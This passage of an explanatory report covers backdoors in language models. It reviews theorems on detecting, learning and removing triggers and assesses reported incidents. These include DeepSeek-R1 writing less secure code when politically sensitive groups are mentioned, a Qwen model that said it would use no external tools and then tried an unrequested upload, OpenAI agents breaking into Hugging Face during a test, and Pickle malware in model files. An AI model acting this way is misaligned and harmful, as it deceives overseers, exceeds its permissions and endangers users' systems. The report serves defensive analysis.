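| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many answers without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security, and the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning failed to learn such a rule. The easy rule also involved a secret, but the defender learned it, so secrecy alone didn't protect the attacker.

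In another experiment, a trigger had to contain every string in a particular set of one to ten. With more strings, the attacker needed more examples to get the error down to 5%, and so did the defender. For each number of strings, the attacker's and defender's typical requirements were the same or one step apart on a scale of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000 examples. Because the steps are wide, a one-step difference could mean that the defender needed slightly more examples or nearly ten times as many.

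Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choices. The attacker's models were 79% to 90% accurate on average, and the defender's were 80% to 88%. Designing these triggers to escape particular detectors did not make them harder to learn from labelled examples.

### What the defender must already have

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, but most owners of a suspect model don't have any. Kaneko suggests collecting them through deliberate attack exercises or after a real attack, but a few may not be enough. With only ten triggers for the easy rule, the defender's models scored between 48% and 54%, about the same as guessing. An attacker who rarely used the backdoor might never leave enough examples for a defender to learn from.

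Kaneko tested one way around this with the multi-string triggers, using an existing trigger reconstruction tool, Piccolo, to generate possible triggers and the backdoored model's responses to label them. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed more examples, and with ten strings most runs never reached the target. Both the search and the labelling used the exact payload, which a real defender may not know, although the paper describes this defender as starting with white-box access alone.

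Learning the rule is also different from noticing that a model has a backdoor. If someone has a poisoned model but no reason to suspect it, they have no triggers to learn from, and the theorem gives them no way to discover the backdoor. Kaneko makes this distinction and also excludes removal from the claim, so "not cryptographic" in the title doesn't mean that backdoors are easy to detect.

The proof also requires a quick and reliable way to check whether the backdoor has been activated, which may not exist for payloads such as insecure code. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs to suit the rule instead of only labelling them, so it seems not to apply to clean-label attacks such as Turner and colleagues', which alter the pictures themselves.

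### Checking one input at a time

A defender may be able to detect triggers without having seen any before. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game in which the defender judges a single input. The attacker chooses an original function $f$, which labels each input 0 or 1, and the distribution that inputs come from. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. Knowing the trigger, the attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that labels it differently from $f$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to work out which.

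The attacker must not know the trigger when choosing the original function, because detection could then be impossible. Suppose every available function labels exactly one input 1 and all others 0. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose the original function that labels it 1, then move that label to another random input in the backdoored version. Whether given the original or the backdoored function, the defender would almost always see one input labeled 1 and have to judge a different input, and so could not tell which function it had.

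With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension of the available functions. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible they are. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, the defender fails about 0.1% of the time, ignoring the constant. If $d$ is a billion, as it might be for a large network, the same backdoor could reduce the defender to guessing.

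The defender first learns how the function normally behaves. They label random inputs with the suspect function, use these examples to predict the label of the input in question, and repeat this with new examples. If most predictions disagree with the label the function gives that input, the input is probably a trigger. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to catch, because the defender can use more examples before one is likely to be mislabeled.

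Such predictions may take too long in practice. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from random examples, and for some classes that no algorithm can efficiently learn. For small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running one tree. But under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size, a class that includes roughly every program of reasonable length. The attacker can scramble such a program to hide what it would normally do. An efficient defence may still exist for the kinds of function that ordinary training produces.

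### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes get correct answers from a backdoored model using only queries, even if the backdoor is undetectable. The guarantee holds however the attacker built the model, because it depends on a mathematical pattern in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change.

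The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow an exactly linear rule, so that

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

for any $r$. Instead of asking the model about $x$, which may contain a trigger, the defender picks a random $r$, asks about $x + r$ and $r$, and subtracts. With suitable inputs, each query looks completely random by itself, so the attacker can't make it contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. Repeating this with several values of $r$ and taking the most common result makes an error much less likely.

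According to Christiano and colleagues, a defender can provably correct a model's individual answers when the true function is almost linear or almost polynomial. When the function is made up largely of a few strong wave-like components, the defender can build an entire clean model. But for a task like recognising a stop sign, there is no known rule for working out a photograph's label from the labels of two random-looking pictures.

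Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) also consider defences that don't require detection. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a larger change. Briefly training the model further may not help, because the signature-based backdoors survive it.

A customer could also demand proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. This proof must cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box attacks change nothing else. The simplest solution is for the customer to supply those numbers. This should also stop Bogdanov and colleagues' attack, which differs from honest training only in the random first layer. But such a proof requires both sides to agree on a procedure in advance, and many customers pay a company because they want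 it to choose one.

### Different attackers, different results

The results are compatible because they give the attacker and the defender different powers.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), signatures | The finished model | Queries | The defender can't feasibly find an input on which the models differ |
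| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), simple networks | Random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | The defender can't feasibly tell the models apart |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random first layer | Weights and unlimited time | The defender has almost no advantage |
| Kaneko | Labels of training examples | Weights and labelled triggers | The defender can learn the trigger rule |
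| Christiano and colleagues | The whole function, but not the choice of trigger | The function and one suspect input | The defender can flag the trigger if the functions are easy to learn |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) | The whole model | Queries | The defender can correct the answers for certain tasks |

An attacker who writes the weights or chooses the random numbers can insert a rule that the model doesn't have to learn from examples. Kaneko's attacker can't do this, because the rule reaches the model only through labels. This attacker also never writes the function directly, so they can't use the scrambling that defeats an efficient defence in Christiano and colleagues' game.

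Which theorem applies depends on where the model came from. If a developer trains a model on web text with their own code and random numbers, the data may be poisoned, but the undetectability proofs don't cover that attack. The proofs are more relevant to a company that downloads finished weights from a stranger, although they cover only a few kinds of network.

None of these theorems covers the theft of training data. They describe backdoors that change how a finished model responds to certain inputs, whereas Feng and Tramèr's data traps take effect during the victim's later training. The theorems also leave open whether an owner who knows no triggers can find a backdoor by examining a model trained on poisoned data. Kaneko's defender needs triggers to start from, and the proofs of undetectability assume a more powerful attacker than one who only poisons training data.

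## What has been observed in deployed models

Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed research papers, security advisories and incident reports up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in a released model. His review was not exhaustive, and he doesn't treat the result as proof that none exists. Two reports about Alibaba's models in October 2026 raised suspicions but did not confirm a backdoor.

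Public repositories contain backdoored models that researchers have uploaded openly. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two of their test models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and both have "backdoor" in their names. Claims of real attacks sometimes rest on such demonstrations. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says the threat has already materialised "in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a model that gave false information.

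### Malicious code in model files

Attackers have repeatedly hidden ordinary malware in model files. Running a model takes both weights and code, and Microsoft treats tampering with each as a separate threat. Malicious code can run as soon as somebody loads the file, even if the weights are harmless. Malware scanners look for such code, but a learned backdoor consists only of numbers among billions of others, so a clean scan is no evidence that the weights are safe.

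Many of these attacks use Pickle, a Python format for saving data that can also run commands when a program opens the file. By 2024, the security company JFrog had found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. One opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's computer. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face had not flagged as unsafe. These also opened reverse shells, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's scanner checks Pickle files against a list of dangerous functions. A ReversingLabs researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* argues that such lists can't keep up with new threats.

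The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face's library, had examined more than 4 million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them (roughly 1.3%). A suspicious file is not necessarily malicious, so this is not a count of attacks. The same article says the malicious models from 2024 contained "hidden backdoors", but here the term means code that gives an intruder access to a computer.

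Attackers have also targeted the software around a model. Matsuoka writes that in July 2025 somebody inserted an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q extension for programmers. A syntax error stopped it from running, and Amazon removed it in the next version. He also cites a study that examined 98,380 "skills", or add-ons for agents, from two public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious. Such attacks can do the same damage as a backdoor in the weights, but replacing the model would not remove them.

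In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve a hacking test that OpenAI had set them, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. A backdoor did not cause the break-in.

### DeepSeek and politically sensitive words

A model whose behaviour changes with certain words is harder to classify when nobody knows why. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a case in DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion weights. The security company ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

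The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system message, most of which described who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person also scored 85 of the answers, and compared with those scores, the language model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

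When the prompt didn't describe the customer, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share was 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure, although they were irrelevant to the tasks.

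The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each description received 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, while the baseline rate would give about 48. With 120 descriptions to compare, chance alone could produce one or two increases that large. CrowdStrike calls several of the differences statistically significant but doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing, because several of the descriptions that made the code less secure involve subjects politically sensitive in China.

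If somebody planted this behaviour as a backdoor, it works badly, with an attack success rate of 27.2% and a false trigger rate of 19%. An attacker using the Tibet description would get about one extra vulnerable program for every 12 requests. By comparison, Pallakonda and colleagues' agents attempted their hidden upload on nearly every triggered request and almost no others.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate names such as Falun Gong with bad things. The model might then do worse work whenever those names appear, even on unrelated tasks. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has harmful side effects elsewhere. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation and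 says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. The researchers used no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. They fit the two-branch formula for a backdoor, with the name as the trigger and the refusal as the payload. But the refusals are visible to users and consistent with published Chinese rules, so fitting the formula isn't enough to distinguish a malicious backdoor from censorship.

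OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies the CrowdStrike experiment as an AI incident because biased and faulty code can cause harm. This classification doesn't require intent, so the entry in the incident database doesn't establish whether anyone introduced the bias deliberately.

In October 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write hackable code when the customer was a US defence contractor. If this is a relative increase, it is less than half the size of DeepSeek's. As with DeepSeek, the difference between customers doesn't show whether somebody planted it or it arose from training.

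### An upload that nobody requested

Later that month, the Canadian AI company Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, reported that another Qwen model had tried to contact a server in Beijing. According to The Indian Express article *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use external tools, but then tried to upload a short piece of test text. The test environment blocked the connection.

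IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* gives Cohere's estimate that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. That could still mean 100 attempts for a service that handles 10 million actions a week. Cohere could not establish whether the behaviour was deliberate.

Other researchers suggested an innocent explanation. Developers train agents on thousands of simulated tasks, and if Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to its own cloud servers, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Cohere investigated by giving the model the start of a network command to complete, and its completions sometimes included an Alibaba address. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened unprompted. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without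 being given a partial command, and it published the raw records.

Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the security company Check Point found that upload destinations varied in a follow-up test. That variation fits a habit learned in training better than theft, since a thief would want the data to reach a server they control. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, also reports follow-up research suggesting that the behaviour was probably accidental.

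The low rate fits either explanation, because a habit from training might appear once in 100,000 actions, and so might a backdoor whose trigger was rare in Cohere's tests. The evidence for a backdoor would be stronger if the model attempted the upload almost every time a specific condition was present, but not on similar requests without it, and none of these accounts identifies such a condition.

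### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

How much the lack of reports should reassure anyone depends on how likely people are to find a backdoor and publish the discovery. Suppose somebody starts with a 20% belief that a particular model has a malicious backdoor, and thinks there is a 5% chance that a report would have appeared if it did. These figures are assumptions for illustration. If no report has appeared, the probability of a backdoor becomes

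$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.95}{0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80} \approx 19\%$$

so the silence hardly matters. If the chance of a report were 90%, the same silence would reduce the probability to about 2.4%.

Many backdoors are probably unlikely to be reported. Ordinary users are unlikely to enter a secret trigger, and those who do may not notice the payload. For example, a security flaw in a program looks like an ordinary mistake. Matsuoka points out that an agent's harmful action can leave the same record whether the cause was a backdoor, a malicious web page or false information in the agent's memory. Even an owner who finds the cause may prefer not to publish it.

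If a common phrase made a popular chatbot produce gibberish, many people would probably complain, so the lack of reports is evidence against that kind of backdoor. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that steals fine-tuning data, because the attacker can collect the data through queries that the victim may never examine.

The security company Origin gives an example from cryptography of a long delay. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that a widely distributed standard could contain a backdoor. Evidence that it did contain one emerged only in 2013, in documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NIST withdrew the standard in 2014, after it had been a default in trusted products for about seven years.

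Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, got an open model to reliably write exploitable code by training it on ten poisoned examples. This took about an hour and cost less than $100. But attackers may seldom need a learned backdoor because, as Matsuoka notes, malware in a model file is easier to make reliable. Malicious backdoors in weights may therefore really be rare.

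### What organisations report and what governments advise

In March 2026, the US National Security Agency released guidance on AI supply chains, which CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* summarises. The guidance cites 2025 research that found several organisations had suffered data poisoning, and a survey in which most organisations had experienced AI-related data leaks, but it gives no figures for either. Neither finding shows that anyone encountered a backdoor, because poisoning can damage a model without adding a trigger and data can leak in many other ways.

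Evidence about the precautions users take is also limited. Matsuoka cites a survey of 82 public configurations for an agent program, which found that none had turned on the sandbox, a setting that restricts which files and programs an agent can reach. The sample may not represent private installations, but it suggests that some users neglect a protection that would work even against an undetected backdoor.

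For provenance, the guidance recommends choosing suppliers that document their training data and known limitations, and keeping a register of approved model versions. It also recommends checksums and digital signatures, but warns that these can't reveal changes made before publication. It advises organisations to keep outside datasets on isolated systems until they have tested them for poisoning and other malicious content, and to prefer file formats that store weights without executable code. Such formats would block Pickle malware but would not affect behaviour the model has learned.

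Some of the advice protects less against backdoors in a model's weights. Performance tests will miss a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. The guidance also suggests pruning or fine-tuning models before use to reduce some poisoning attacks, but in removal experiments these methods often left backdoors working. Monitoring outputs could catch a payload when it appears, if an agent's owner monitors its tool calls as well as its replies.

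For private training data, including fine-tuning data, the guidance recommends removing unnecessary details and using anonymisation or differential privacy where possible. Organisations can also replace sensitive records with synthetic ones. The guidance warns that these measures don't prevent extraction but can reduce the damage. This understates how well differential privacy can work. It almost completely stopped the theft of queries in Zhang, Sun and colleagues' experiment, although the model lost most of its mathematical ability.

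The guidance treats tampered models and exposed training data as separate risks. A company that followed it could test a downloaded model for harmful answers without considering that somebody might have designed the model to leak the company's records after fine-tuning.

In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to The Indian Express. Matsuoka argues that a model's country of origin is not evidence of a backdoor, because anyone who later fine-tunes, compresses or repackages the model can add one. Banning one developer's products would not stop an attacker from tampering with another's model.

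### Scanning a million models

The guidance suggests using model scanners but warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify. In an example with assumed figures, a repository holds 1,000,000 models and 1 in 10,000 has a backdoor, which makes 100 backdoored models. A scanner detects 88% of them, about the rate that Microsoft's scanner achieved on backdoors with a fixed sentence as their payload, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It then raises 88 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

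$$\frac{88}{88 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

so investigators would have to examine about 115 flagged models for each backdoor they found, and the scanner would still miss 12.

Running a second scanner with the same error rates on the flagged models would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. About 77 true alarms and 100 false ones would then remain. But the mistakes may well overlap, since both scanners could flag error-prone clean models, as TrojAI's detectors often did.

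The assumed false positive rate of 1% may also be too low. At 95% confidence, Microsoft's test on 13 clean models can't rule out a rate of up to about 21%. A scanner with that rate would have about a 5% chance, $(1-0.21)^{13}$, of flagging none of the 13. It would also produce about 206,000 false alarms in the million-model scan.

The false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000 for half of the alarms to be real. A scanner's developers would have to test it on about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that its rate was that low.
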